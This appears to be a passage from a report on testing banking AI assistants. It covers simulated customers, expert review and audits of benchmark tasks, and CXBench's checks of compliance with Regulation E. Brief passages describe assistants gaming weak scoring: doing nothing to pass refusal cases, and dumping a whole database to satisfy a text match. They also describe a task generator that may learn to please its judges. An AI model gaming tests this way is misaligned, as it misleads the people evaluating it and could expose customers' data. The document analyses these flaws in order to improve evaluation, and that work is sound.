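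In side-by-side comparisons, nine human raters preferred these customers about 70% of the time to ones made difficult by instructions alone. But Shim and colleagues did not check whether success rates with them were closer to those with real people. The rates may well be further away, because the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study rarely showed any emotion. Difficult simulated customers are useful for finding faults, but a bank should report results from these tests separately from its estimate of everyday performance.

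Simulated customers can also help fix an assistant's faults. Shim and colleagues trained a small model only on conversations with cooperative customers who were booking travel. It succeeded with 91.6% of such customers but only 61.2% of those who also asked for unavailable services. After training that included difficult customers, the second figure rose to 85.7%, and the first did not fall.

### Profiles from real conversations

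A bank with old customer chats could instead copy the behaviour of the real people in them. RealUserSim (2026) extracts a structured manual from a real conversation and has a model follow it. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) goes further with a method called CUE ("calibrated user embeddings").

1. A trained program turns a real conversation into a list of numbers that should represent how the person writes and behaves, with as little as possible about the subject.
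2. A small language model turns the numbers into written instructions about behaviour and style.
3. The software adds eight examples from similar conversations in its training data.
4. Any language model can then use all this, along with the task, to play the customer.

The software creates a new simulated customer by generating a new list of numbers rather than starting from a real conversation. The training collection had about 170,000 conversations, many from customer service. For each conversation used in training, a language model compared what the person wrote with what four simulated users would have written at the same point, so CUE could learn which habits to suppress.

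Kantharuban and Mueller tested CUE and several earlier methods on 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the assistant had succeeded 61% of the time. PPol, one of the earlier methods, repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas until they seem realistic. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the assistant's success rate with each simulated customer and its rate with people, for three models playing the customer.

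| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT 5.4 Mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

CUE matched or beat the other two personas with every model, but it was clearly better than no persona only with Gemini. With Llama, the simulated customer with no persona was the closest of the four. PPol had some of the best scores for natural conversation but some of the worst for success rates, so a bank that chose its simulated customer for sounding human could get a less accurate test.

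The comparison is not entirely fair to RealUserSim. Kantharuban and Mueller developed CUE themselves, and they gave it example messages that RealUserSim did not get. When the simulated customers were newly invented rather than copied from particular people, RealUserSim came within 5 points on GPT 5.4 Mini and CUE came within 10. RealUserSim's profiles also came from people's general chats with AI. A bank that built profiles from its own customers' chats, as NatWest did with phone calls, might get better results.

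Predicting which conversations will fail is harder than matching the overall rate. Kantharuban and Mueller measured this with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the simulation predicts successes and failures. A simulation that succeeded at random 61% of the time would score about 0.50. CUE scored 0.46, 0.57 and 0.62 with the three models. A perfect score is unrealistic because the same person might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The scores may be slightly too high, because CUE's profile comes from the complete conversation and could contain hints of how it ended.

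### What it takes to show that a ranking is right

A bank that only wants to choose between two versions of its assistant can tolerate a simulated customer that is too easy. Suppose versions A and B have success rates of *h*_A and *h*_B with people, and the simulation overstates them by *b*_A and *b*_B. The simulated difference is then

(*h*_A − *h*_B) + (*b*_A − *b*_B).

If the simulation inflates the scores of both versions of the assistant equally, the difference between them is exactly right, even if both scores are 14 points too high. If the inflation differs between versions by more than the true difference, the simulation can give the worse version the higher score.

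Differences between simulated and real customers could easily affect one version of an assistant more than another. For example, version A might ask for all five details of a transfer in one message, while version B asks for them one at a time. A simulated customer answers all five of A's questions at once, so A looks faster and just as accurate. Real customers might answer only two, and if A then guesses the rest, B is the better assistant, but the simulation would not show this.

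Neither study with people can settle how often this happens, because each used only one assistant. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the assistant, but only with simulated customers. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge they did not test whether CUE preserves the ranking of assistants. In Nubank's comparison, the simulation was 8 points too lenient on one version and 12 points too harsh on another, but it still ordered five of the six pairs correctly.

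A proper test would have people and simulated customers use the same series of versions of the assistant, then compare the two rankings. With five versions, a random ranking would put at least nine of the ten pairs in the right order only 4% of the time, so such a result would be fairly convincing. The versions also have to differ enough for the results from people to show the true order. If 495 people talked to each of two versions that succeed about 64% of the time, the difference in success rates would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Detecting smaller improvements would require many more conversations than most banks would pay participants for.

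Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many assistants in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each field to see whether the assistants rank in the same order. A bank can also get some of this evidence by recording the simulation's prediction before each live test. In either case, it should compare the results separately for the main groups of speakers among its customers, because a version that does better on average may be worse for one group.

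## What expert review catches and what it misses

A test gives the wrong result if its reference answer is wrong, even if the customer in it is perfectly realistic. Banks rely mainly on expert reviewers to find these mistakes, but reviewers can miss several of them when a draft is fluent.

### Five checks on one case

In an invented example, a customer of a Malaysian bank writes on 10 June that she lost her debit card that morning. The assistant replies that it has blocked the card ending in 4417 and asks whether she wants a new one. She says yes, by express delivery. The reference answer is an order for a new debit card, sent by express to her home address, for a fee of RM12. Her record shows a fixed-deposit account, a debit card ending in 4471, a home address and an office address.

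| What the reviewer checks | Fault in this case | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The situation can occur | The bank issues no debit cards for fixed deposits | Know the bank's products |
| The history is consistent | The assistant blocked card 4417, but the customer's card is 4471 | Compare the messages with the record |
| The reference answer is right, and is the only right one | The bank's policy allows delivery to either address, but the reference answer accepts only one | Look for another acceptable answer |
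| The facts match current product terms | The fee rose to RM15 on 1 June | Look up the current fee |
| The assistant has enough information | Express orders need a mobile number, which appears nowhere in the case | Carry out the reference answer |

The conversation sounds normal, so an expert who only read it might approve it. Finding all five faults requires checking the customer's record, the fee table and the delivery policy, and trying to place the order.

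The reviewer also has to decide what the case should test. Adding a mobile number to the record would keep the order as the correct result. Leaving it out and changing the reference answer to a request for the number would test whether the assistant notices missing details.

### Filters that run before the experts

Software can remove many bad drafts before an expert reviews them. A format check rejects a case with a missing field or a letter in an account number. Duplicate removal finds cases that differ only in names or wording. It also has to compare the reference answers, because transfers of RM250 and RM251 look like duplicates but fall on different sides of Malaysia's authentication threshold.

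The most useful filter executes the reference solution in a test copy of the bank's systems. In the invented case, the order would fail because the mobile number is missing. If the filter also replayed the earlier actions, it would detect that card 4417 does not exist. But it would not detect that the office address was equally acceptable.

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, describe a more elaborate system that Salesforce built to generate tasks for τ-bench's online shop and airline.

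1. A program checks the format of each draft and executes every action in its reference solution.
2. Further programs test the result against the company's policies. They can catch actions that are valid separately but not together, such as cancelling an order and also returning it.
3. Several language models compare the changes in the database with the customer's request. They score the draft on criteria such as correctness and completeness, and the majority decides.
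4. If a draft fails, another model summarises the objections and the generator tries again, up to three times for the shop and five for the airline.

With this feedback, 70% of drafts passed, compared with 28% without it. However, the pass rate would rise whether the generator used the judges' objections to correct real faults or merely learned to write tasks these judges accept.

Salesforce designed the method to produce training data, so a bank would have to adapt it for testing. After the review, the team kept only conversations in which GPT-4o completed the task. A test suite filtered this way would lose the cases that are hardest for assistants.

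A majority vote helps most when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same errors, it is right only 80% of the time.

Judges should also vote without seeing an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the judge's accuracy on 219 samples fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when its input included a wrong label. The judge switched to that label on 17 of the 167 samples it had classified correctly without it.

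### What audits found in published suites

The tasks in τ-bench were written by hand and tried out on assistants to remove ambiguities. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, one customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the test accepts only one.

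Some reference answers also broke the company's rules. In one, the airline gives a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although its policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. Running this solution would not reveal the error, because the tool issues the certificate without raising an error. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults limited a perfect assistant's score to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

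They corrected the tasks and tested three models again. The table shows average success rates over three runs of the airline tasks.

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

After the corrections, GPT-5 moved from last to first. The original scores were so close that their order could have been due to chance, but the corrected scores suggest that the faults had hidden a real difference. Wrong reference answers do not always distort a ranking, since ALMITA's unfiltered tests ranked assistants almost exactly as the curated ones did. Distortion is more likely when the wrong answers are common and penalise a particular kind of correct response.

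Auditors do not fully agree on which tasks are faulty. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists 24 tasks in *τ-bench (airline, original)* as faulty. The highest score is 58.8% on that version and 83.1% on *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which leaves those tasks out.

A faulty test can also make an assistant look better than it is. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) calculated that an assistant that did nothing would pass 6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench and 38% of the airline tasks, a higher airline score than that of an assistant based on GPT-4o. In the tasks it would pass, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

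A bank's suite could easily reward an assistant that does nothing, because many of its cases should end in a refusal. If a quarter of them do, a silent assistant scores 25% when the suite checks only outcomes. The bank can require the assistant to give the right reason for refusing, as FraudBench does for some cases, and report the do-nothing score beside the scores of the assistants it tests.

Zhu and colleagues also found a few tasks in which the scoring program only checks whether the reply contains a certain piece of text. An assistant that printed the whole database would pass these tasks, even though doing so in a bank would be a serious data breach.

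Researchers compiled a checklist of problems found in test suites and applied it to ten popular suites. Seven had tasks that an assistant could pass without the intended skill or fail despite having it, and seven had scoring methods that could misjudge the result. The checklist recommends writing a program that solves each task, to prove that a solution exists, and looking closely at easy tasks that every assistant fails.

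*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) checked the verdicts of four suites that test how well models use tools. Three experts read the complete records of 496 runs, including every tool call and change to the data. The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per run. The experts disagreed with the official verdict in 92 runs (18.5%).

| Suite | Scoring method | Runs audited | Verdicts the experts rejected |
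|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, shop | Database comparison and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Comparison of tool calls and simulated data | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In one τ²-Bench task, which Vaghasiya and colleagues list under retail although it concerns flights, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the assistant correctly answered $708. It made every expected tool call and left the database in the right state. But the test failed it because the reply did not contain "1628", a total that wrongly included the cancelled reservations. A reviewer would have found this mistake by calculating the total from the customer's request, but not by only checking that $1,628 looked like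 a plausible price.

The audit tested only one model on each suite, and Vaghasiya and colleagues offer their own benchmark as a remedy. They do not report how often the three experts agreed before discussing their differences, so some of the 92 verdicts may be debatable.

A verdict can be rejected even when the reference answer is right. LiveMCPBench includes steps written by people, but its default scoring software normally ignores them and has a model write new criteria for every run. The same set-up scored between 57.9% and 76.8% across 23 runs. Expert review of the cases does little good if the scoring software does not use what the experts approved, so a bank has to review the scoring as well.

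Sierra has since repaired its suites. Barres and colleagues list more than 75 fixes in τ³-bench, the 2026 release that added τ-Banking. They removed wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible conditions and added missing fallback behaviour. Many of the fixes came from Amazon's audit, and they also credit outside contributors, including Anthropic.

The fixes cover airline, shop and banking tasks, but there is no published count for banking alone. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists these fixes with version 1.0.0, so the task updates in version 1.0.1 were probably additional changes. τ-Banking therefore seems to have needed further repairs even though two reviewers had audited every task.

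Public suites improve because many outsiders run them and report faults. A bank that keeps its cases private gives up this help, so it needs to schedule its own audits and investigate every case that several good assistants fail in the same way.

### Measuring how well reviewers do

A bank can measure its reviewers by having two of them judge the same drafts independently. In an invented example, they review 200 drafts:

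| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 150 | 20 |
| A rejects | 10 | 20 |

Reviewers A and B agree on 170 of the 200 drafts, or 85%. A accepts 85% of the drafts and B accepts 80%, so they would agree on 71% by chance (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20). Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48, which is moderate agreement. The reviewing instructions are probably unclear for some of the 30 disputed drafts.

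When nearly all drafts are good, percent agreement is a poor measure of how consistently reviewers judge them. Suppose two reviewers each reject five of 200 drafts, with no overlap. They agree on 95% of the drafts, but κ is slightly below zero. Either the reviewers are looking for different things or one of them is rejecting drafts at random.

The overlap between reviewers can also be used to estimate how many faulty drafts both missed. In the table, A rejected 30 drafts, B rejected 40, and 20 of these were the same. If all the rejections were justified, B found 20 of A's 30 faulty drafts, or two thirds. If B's 40 rejections were also two thirds of all the faulty drafts, there were 60 in total. The reviewers found 50 between them, so about ten remain.

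This estimate assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If some faults are hard for everybody to see, the real number is higher than the estimate. For example, two experts who see the same plausible but wrong reference answer may both accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that agreement can overstate quality when reviewers have seen the same suggestions from a model.

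A bank should also record how many drafts its reviewers reject and how many they edit, preferably for each of the five checks. A low rate is hard to interpret, because the drafts may have been good or the reviewers may have been tired.

Seeded errors help to distinguish these explanations. Someone puts known faults into some drafts, and the bank counts how many the reviewers find. Suppose the reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded faults, or 80%, and reject 60 of 1,000 ordinary drafts for real faults. Then about 75 of the ordinary drafts were probably faulty, and about 15 of those remain among the 940 accepted cases. That error rate of 1.6% is more than three times Ryt Bank's limit for transfers.

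Fifty seeded faults give only a rough estimate, because the true detection rate could be from about 67% to 89%, which would leave between 7 and 30 real faults undetected. The seeded faults also have to resemble real ones. A misspelled bank name is easier to find than an outdated fee, so a suite seeded mainly with spelling mistakes would overstate its reviewers' detection rate.

### Whether a draft influences its reviewer

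None of the available studies of how drafts influence reviewers concerns banking. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) offers the most direct comparison between people who saw a model's suggestions and people who did not. In that study, 410 paid online workers assigned themes to quotes from community discussions, some without help and others with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

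The suggestions moved the workers' choices strongly towards the model's. The workers felt more confident but were no faster. On the main set of quotes, they took 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about the suggestions.

When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the models' measured performance rose. A bank could have the same problem if a model drafts its reference answers and another model from the same family runs the assistant. However, many of the quotes had several defensible labels, so a worker who followed a suggestion was not necessarily wrong. A suggestion is less likely to sway someone checking a transfer amount, which is less open to interpretation.

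Beck and colleagues had 2,784 participants do a task with definite answers: checking emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to supply the right one. Those who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors than people who liked it.

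Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without them. It does suggest that a bank could have one person find the faults in a draft and another repair them. If an expert who rejects a draft also has to rewrite it, approving it is the quickest way to finish.

People who work without a draft also make mistakes, especially omissions. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels describing speakers, annotators judged each text before seeing the model's answer. A later review of the texts where the annotators and the model disagreed found that most of the labels the annotators had assigned were right, but that they had often missed about half of the labels that applied. The model had found some of the missing labels. For a bank, a model may therefore be more useful for checking an expert's answer than for drafting one that the expert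 sees first.

Medicine provides the best evidence that reviewing drafts can work. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes clinical notes, cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is absent. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often correct specific details such as names and doses.

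A bank expert reviewing an invented conversation can't check it against memory, as a doctor can when reviewing a note from a visit they attended, so the expert must work out the correct result from the customer's records and the bank's rules. Errors in amounts and account numbers are probably the easiest to correct. Omissions, such as a missing authentication step, are easier to overlook.

### Reviewing a draft or deriving the answer again

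Reviewing generated drafts mainly saves time. Vaghasiya's team needed 11 minutes per task, and at that rate one person would take about nine weeks to review 2,000 cases. Writing them by hand at two hours each would take about 100 weeks. Experts who write every case themselves will produce a smaller suite, which may lack the situations in which the assistant fails.

An expert has reason to derive the answer independently, because some faults survived earlier checks and there is evidence that suggestions influence judgement. The expert doesn't need to write the whole test case. The model drafts the conversation, and the expert sees the messages, the customer's record and the current rules, but not the model's reference answer. The expert then fills in the correct fields, and a program compares the two answers.

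Suppose, as an invented example, that the model gets 5% of its reference answers wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of these errors leave 1% of the suite with a wrong answer. If an expert instead derives each answer independently and is wrong 3% of the time, both the expert and the model would be wrong on 0.15% of cases (0.05 × 0.03). Some of those errors would still be caught because the two wrong answers differ. This calculation fails if the expert and the model both rely on the same outdated fee table. Some disagreements will also reveal that a case has two right answers.

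For cases that move money, the independent answer seems worth the extra minutes. Checking only a sample would save little time, because showing that the reference answers meet the 0.5% error limit takes 598 error-free cases, the same number needed for the assistant. Product questions have a looser limit, so a sample of 149 would be enough, and experts could review the other drafts in the usual way.

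## How compliance with banking rules is tested

Many banking rules govern what a bank has to tell a customer, when it has to do so, and whether the customer has to agree first. An assistant can reach the right result without following these rules, so a process check tests whether it took the required steps. A run that passes the outcome check but fails the process check is a false-pass, because a suite that checked only the result would count it as a success.

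Test suites differ in how they check for such failures. Ryt Bank and NatWest had experts rate compliance. An expert can notice a breach that nobody thought to list in advance, but a rating does not show which duty the assistant neglected, and the experts have to repeat their ratings whenever the assistant changes. τ-Banking relies almost entirely on the final state of the bank's records, so it misses any step that leaves no record.

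Another approach turns each legal duty into a test of the conversation itself. These tests run automatically and identify which duty the assistant breached. However, they cover only the duties somebody has written down, and a misreading of the law produces wrong verdicts in every case that depends on that reading. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) shows in detail how this works.

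### From a regulation to a rule card

CXBench has 120 customer-service tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. Genesys, which sells contact-centre software, paid for part of the work, and one of the researchers works there. The team extracted 55 obligations from US regulations, then merged duplicates, leaving 53. For each obligation, it wrote a rule card, a short record that links the duty to the evidence a tester should find in the conversation.

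One card comes from Regulation E, which governs electronic transfers of consumers' money in the United States. A customer may report an error orally, and the bank may require the customer to confirm it in writing. If it does, it must tell the customer about the requirement, and where to send the confirmation, when the customer reports the error. This duty matters because a customer who doesn't know about the requirement will probably not meet it. If the confirmation does not arrive within ten business days, the bank may withhold the provisional credit it would otherwise owe during a longer investigation.

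| Part of the rule card | Content for this duty |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, 12 CFR 1005.11(b)(2) |
| When it applies | The customer reports the error orally, and the bank requires written confirmation |
| Required information | That the customer must confirm in writing, and the address |
| Evidence | The assistant gives the customer this information during the conversation |
| Test | The information comes before the assistant asks the customer to approve the draft of the dispute |

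The test in the last row uses a later deadline than the regulation does. Under the regulation, the address is due when the customer reports the error, but in a chat that report may stretch over several messages, so the researchers chose a point that a grader can identify in every transcript. An assistant that gave the address ten messages after the complaint could pass the test and still be late under the regulation.

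### One dispute, from complaint to verdict

In one banking task, the customer writes that a cash machine paid out $60 but the bank took $100 from the account on 12 June 2026. In the task file, this report counts as oral, and the bank requires written confirmation. GPT-5.4 Mini plays the customer and has the private facts, such as the transaction number and the $40 difference. The assistant has to get the information it needs from the customer and the bank's records.

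A compliant conversation could go as follows.

1. The assistant looks up the transaction and uses a tool to classify the error.
2. It tells the customer that the bank needs the report in writing, and gives the address.
3. It prepares a draft dispute with the transaction, merchant, amount and reason.
4. It asks the customer to approve the draft. The simulated customer compares these four fields with the facts it has.
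5. The test software submits the dispute if the draft matches what the customer approved. The assistant cannot submit it.

The customer's approval of the draft only authorises the bank to file this particular dispute and does not count as the written confirmation in Regulation E.

If the assistant skips the second step, the bank's records will still contain the same dispute, so the outcome check passes. The process check fails, which makes the run a false-pass.

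The process check has two parts. The first is a program that tests everything that depends on order, authority or matching values, and it gives the same result every time it runs on the same conversation. In this task, it checks that the draft, approval and submission happened in that order, that the submitted fields match the approved ones, and that the assistant did not try to submit the dispute itself.

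A program cannot easily check whether a message told the customer that they must confirm in writing, because the task requires no exact wording. "Please also send us this in writing" followed by the address would be enough, as would a formal paragraph, but "You may hear from us by post" would not. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore checks the transcript against a list of requirements for the task. It also looks for statements the assistant should not make, such as promising a result that the bank cannot guarantee. For each requirement, the judge gives a verdict, a severity, the place in the transcript and the evidence, so a compliance officer can look up the message.

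A run passes the process check only if it passes every fixed check and every item on the judge's list.

The duty in this case depends on an oral report, but customers type their messages in a text chat. A bank adapting this case to its own assistant would need its lawyers to decide whether a typed message counts as oral or written notice before anyone could write the reference answer.

A second version of the case, in which the bank does not require written confirmation, would also be useful. An assistant that recited the notice in every dispute would pass the original, but in the second version it would give the customer needless paperwork.

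### Results in banking and five other fields

Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, or 840 runs in total. The assistants achieved the right outcome in 582 runs (69.29%) but passed both checks in only 116 (13.81%). The other 466 runs with the right outcome were false-passes, so four in five apparent successes had a fault in the process.

| Field (140 runs each) | Passed the outcome check | Passed both checks | False-passes as a share of outcome passes |
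|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 132 (94.29%) | 8 (5.71%) | 94% |
| Government benefits | 118 (84.29%) | 6 (4.29%) | 95% |
| Insurance | 113 (80.71%) | 25 (17.86%) | 78% |
| Utilities | 106 (75.71%) | 37 (26.43%) | 65% |
| Telecommunications | 94 (67.14%) | 37 (26.43%) | 61% |
| Healthcare | 19 (13.57%) | 3 (2.14%) | 84% |

Of the six fields, banking had the best outcomes but nearly the worst compliance. A bank that scored these assistants only on the final state of its records would conclude they were almost ready for customers.

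The process check also separated models that the outcome check did not. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both achieved the right outcome in 77.5% of runs, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks on 26 tasks and DeepSeek on 16. GPT-5.4 achieved the right outcome in only 64.2% of runs but passed both checks on 25 tasks. Most of these differences between models could be due to chance, since only six of the 21 pairs of models clearly differed after correction for multiple comparisons.

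### How reliable the verdicts are

The model judge strongly affects the results. It alone rejected 329 of the 466 false-passes, the fixed checks alone rejected 38, and both rejected the other 99. Without the judge, 137 of the 582 runs with the right outcome would have failed, a failure rate of 24% instead of 80%.

One expert read 120 transcripts in which GPT-5.4 Mini was the assistant, and the team compared the expert's verdicts with the judge's.

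| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert: pass | 23 | 4 |
| Expert: fail | 10 | 83 |

They agreed on 88% of the transcripts, which gives a κ of 0.69. Of the 87 runs the judge failed, only 4 (about 5%) were failed by mistake. If the same share of banking's 124 false-passes were mistakes, about six more runs would pass, and the banking pass rate would rise from 5.7% to 10%. Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between the outcome and process results.

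The judge's passes are less trustworthy, because the expert found a fault in 10 of the 33. A bank that used such a judge would pass some conversations that broke its rules. As long as passes are rare, people can check them all. Vaghasiya's team needed 11 minutes per run for its audit. At that rate, one person could read all 116 runs that passed both checks in about 21 hours, and the eight banking runs in an hour and a half.

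The judge can also fail runs that comply, which becomes a problem as assistants improve. It failed 4 of the 27 runs that the expert passed, or 15%. If that rate held, a perfect assistant would seem to break the rules in about one conversation in seven. A bank could not use such a judge to test whether an assistant meets a limit like Ryt Bank's 0.5% unless people reviewed the failures.

These error rates are also provisional. The team used the 120 transcripts to refine the judge, so the transcripts are not an independent test, and they come from one assistant and one expert. Replacing the judge with GPT-6 Astra on 720 transcripts barely changed the overall pass rate (14.7% instead of 13.9%), and the combined process verdicts agreed in 92% of runs. But both judges come from OpenAI. GLM-5.1's pass rate also rose by nearly 7 points with the new judge, so a bank should use the same judge when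 it compares versions of its assistant.

### How strict the standard is

A run fails if any item fails, even one the judge classes as minor. If an assistant had to meet 12 independent requirements and met each 95% of the time, it would meet all 12 in 54% of conversations. A pass rate of 5.7% therefore does not mean that the assistants ignored 94% of the rules. It also does not show how many of the 124 banking false-passes involved a missing legal notice and how many involved a smaller lapse. A bank should report the pass rate for each duty, since a missing fraud notice and a clumsy sequence of look-ups need different responses.

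Some faults are small, as in one published insurance run. GPT-5.4 Mini prepared a request to review a written-off vehicle and recorded the required notices. It then corrected the draft, and the customer approved the new version. The judge objected partly because the assistant had not clearly carried the notices over to the corrected draft. More seriously, the assistant never checked whether the person reporting the claim had the authority to do so.

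Some requirements do not come from the law. In insurance, the assistant has to read a summary of the policy before it checks the reporter's authority. Yu and colleagues took this order from institutions' working procedures, and assistants failed to follow it in 47 of the 466 false-passes. When they removed this requirement, Qwen3.6 Plus passed both checks on 24 tasks instead of 18. They stress that a false-pass is not a finding that an assistant broke the law.

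The assistants received policy instructions but may not have seen every item on the grading list. An assistant could therefore fail for leaving out a step that its instructions had not made clear. A bank would still benefit from finding this out, but it would need to rewrite the instructions rather than change the model.

The interpretation of the law is another weak point, because no lawyer independently validated the requirements. Three senior software engineers reviewed how each duty became a test, and people from industry supplied scenarios, reviewed the encoded rules and annotated transcripts. A bank can improve on this with little effort, because its compliance lawyers would have to approve 53 short cards rather than read 2,000 conversations.

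In the main experiment, the test software kept control of the final submission. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, the number of tasks on which it passed both checks fell from 25 to one. Most of that drop came from the grader, which still included a rule against submitting directly and so penalised the assistant for using the tools it had been given. The result is therefore not strong evidence for keeping the final step away from the assistant.

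Without that rule, nine tasks passed. When Yu and colleagues also removed the checks on the customer's approval and on matching fields, 22 passed, which is too close to 25 to distinguish the two. A bank would want to keep those two checks, because filing a dispute without the customer's approval is a real fault. The paper describes the two set-ups as using the same recorded conversations, but their outcome rates differ (64.2% and 67.5%), which should not happen if the conversations and outcome checks were identical.

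CXBench's banking figures come from only 20 tasks, with one attempt per model. None of the seven models is among today's strongest, so newer assistants may well do better. The false-passes are still good evidence that an outcome check can miss most process faults, because all seven models had them in at least 43% of runs.

### What supervisors expect

A bank also has to satisfy its regulators, who publish both binding rules and non-binding guidance.

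In Britain, banks must follow the Consumer Duty, a set of rules on how financial firms treat retail customers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator responsible for it, has no separate rules for AI. The Duty therefore applies to an assistant as it does to a call centre. The FCA (2026) interprets the Duty by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm offering the same product. This standard does not include a pass rate for assistants, so each bank has to decide what a prudent firm would test.

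The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October and updated on 1 December, gives examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and trials with firms. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins list three subjects it covers: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

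According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the examples add no new requirements. The part closest to a test suite covers testing results across customer groups. A bank could apply it by reporting scores separately for vulnerable customers and for different groups of speakers. The FCA also holds firms responsible for AI they buy from others, so a bank cannot leave the testing to its supplier.

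An earlier FCA review of how well customers understand what firms tell them is more specific about method. Financial Institutions News' *FCA sets out good practice for consumer understanding outcome* reports that the regulator surveyed 38 firms in September 2025 and considered it good practice to test communications both before and after launch. The FCA's *Consumer understanding* allows smaller firms to test in proportion to their size. The review covers communications in general, which seems to include an assistant's explanation of a fee.

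The FCA has also begun to address assistants that act for customers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently. A process check like CXBench's could test this by requiring the assistant to explain an action before asking for approval.

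Lawyers disagree about how much the October examples help. David Rundle of the law firm BCLP argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Although the examples are not binding, a bank should still take them seriously. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings the FCA detected in the use of AI at more than 200 firms.

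More practical advice may come from the FCA's live testing programme, in which firms try out AI under the regulator's oversight. The FCA named NatWest, Monzo and Santander among the first participants, and the programme covers how to evaluate an AI system and monitor it in use. QA Financial's *Barclays, UBS and Lloyds join FCA’s live AI testing push in UK* (2026) reports that a second group is testing until the end of 2026 and that an evaluation report is due in the first quarter of 2027.

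In the United States, Regulation E is binding whether a person or an assistant takes the customer's report. State agencies supervise about 79% of the country's banks. In September 2026, their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), published a guide to inspecting banks' AI. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It places no new duty on banks, but a bank can use the questions to decide which test records to keep.

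US agencies also publish guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. RiskTemplate, which sells compliance templates, lists 2026 guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, as the replacement for SR 11-7, the long-standing guidance. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which supplies compliance software, interprets new joint guidance to mean that banks must validate and monitor vendors' AI as thoroughly as models they build themselves.

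"Must" is probably too strong, because the federal banking agencies' own rules have stated since 2021 that supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. A bank also needs to check the scope of the current guidance before assuming that a conversational assistant counts as a model under it. It is still sensible to test a vendor's assistant as thoroughly as one built in-house, because its failures could cause the bank's own customers to miss notices.

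### Keeping cases up to date

Yu and colleagues recommend issuing new versions of the rule cards, tasks and grading criteria as regulations and procedures change. To find the affected cases, a bank needs a record of what each one depends on. The identifiers in CXBench's cash machine task already show the rule and the country. A fuller record for a similar case at an invented bank could look like this:

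| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Regulation E, 12 CFR 1005.11(b)(2) |
| Jurisdiction | United States |
| Kind of requirement | Law |
| Date the rule took effect, and end date if any | As given in the regulation |
| Last legal check | 1 December 2026 |
| Bank settings used | Written confirmation required; postal address for disputes |
| Date of the conversation | 12 June 2026 |
| Person responsible | A named member of the compliance team |

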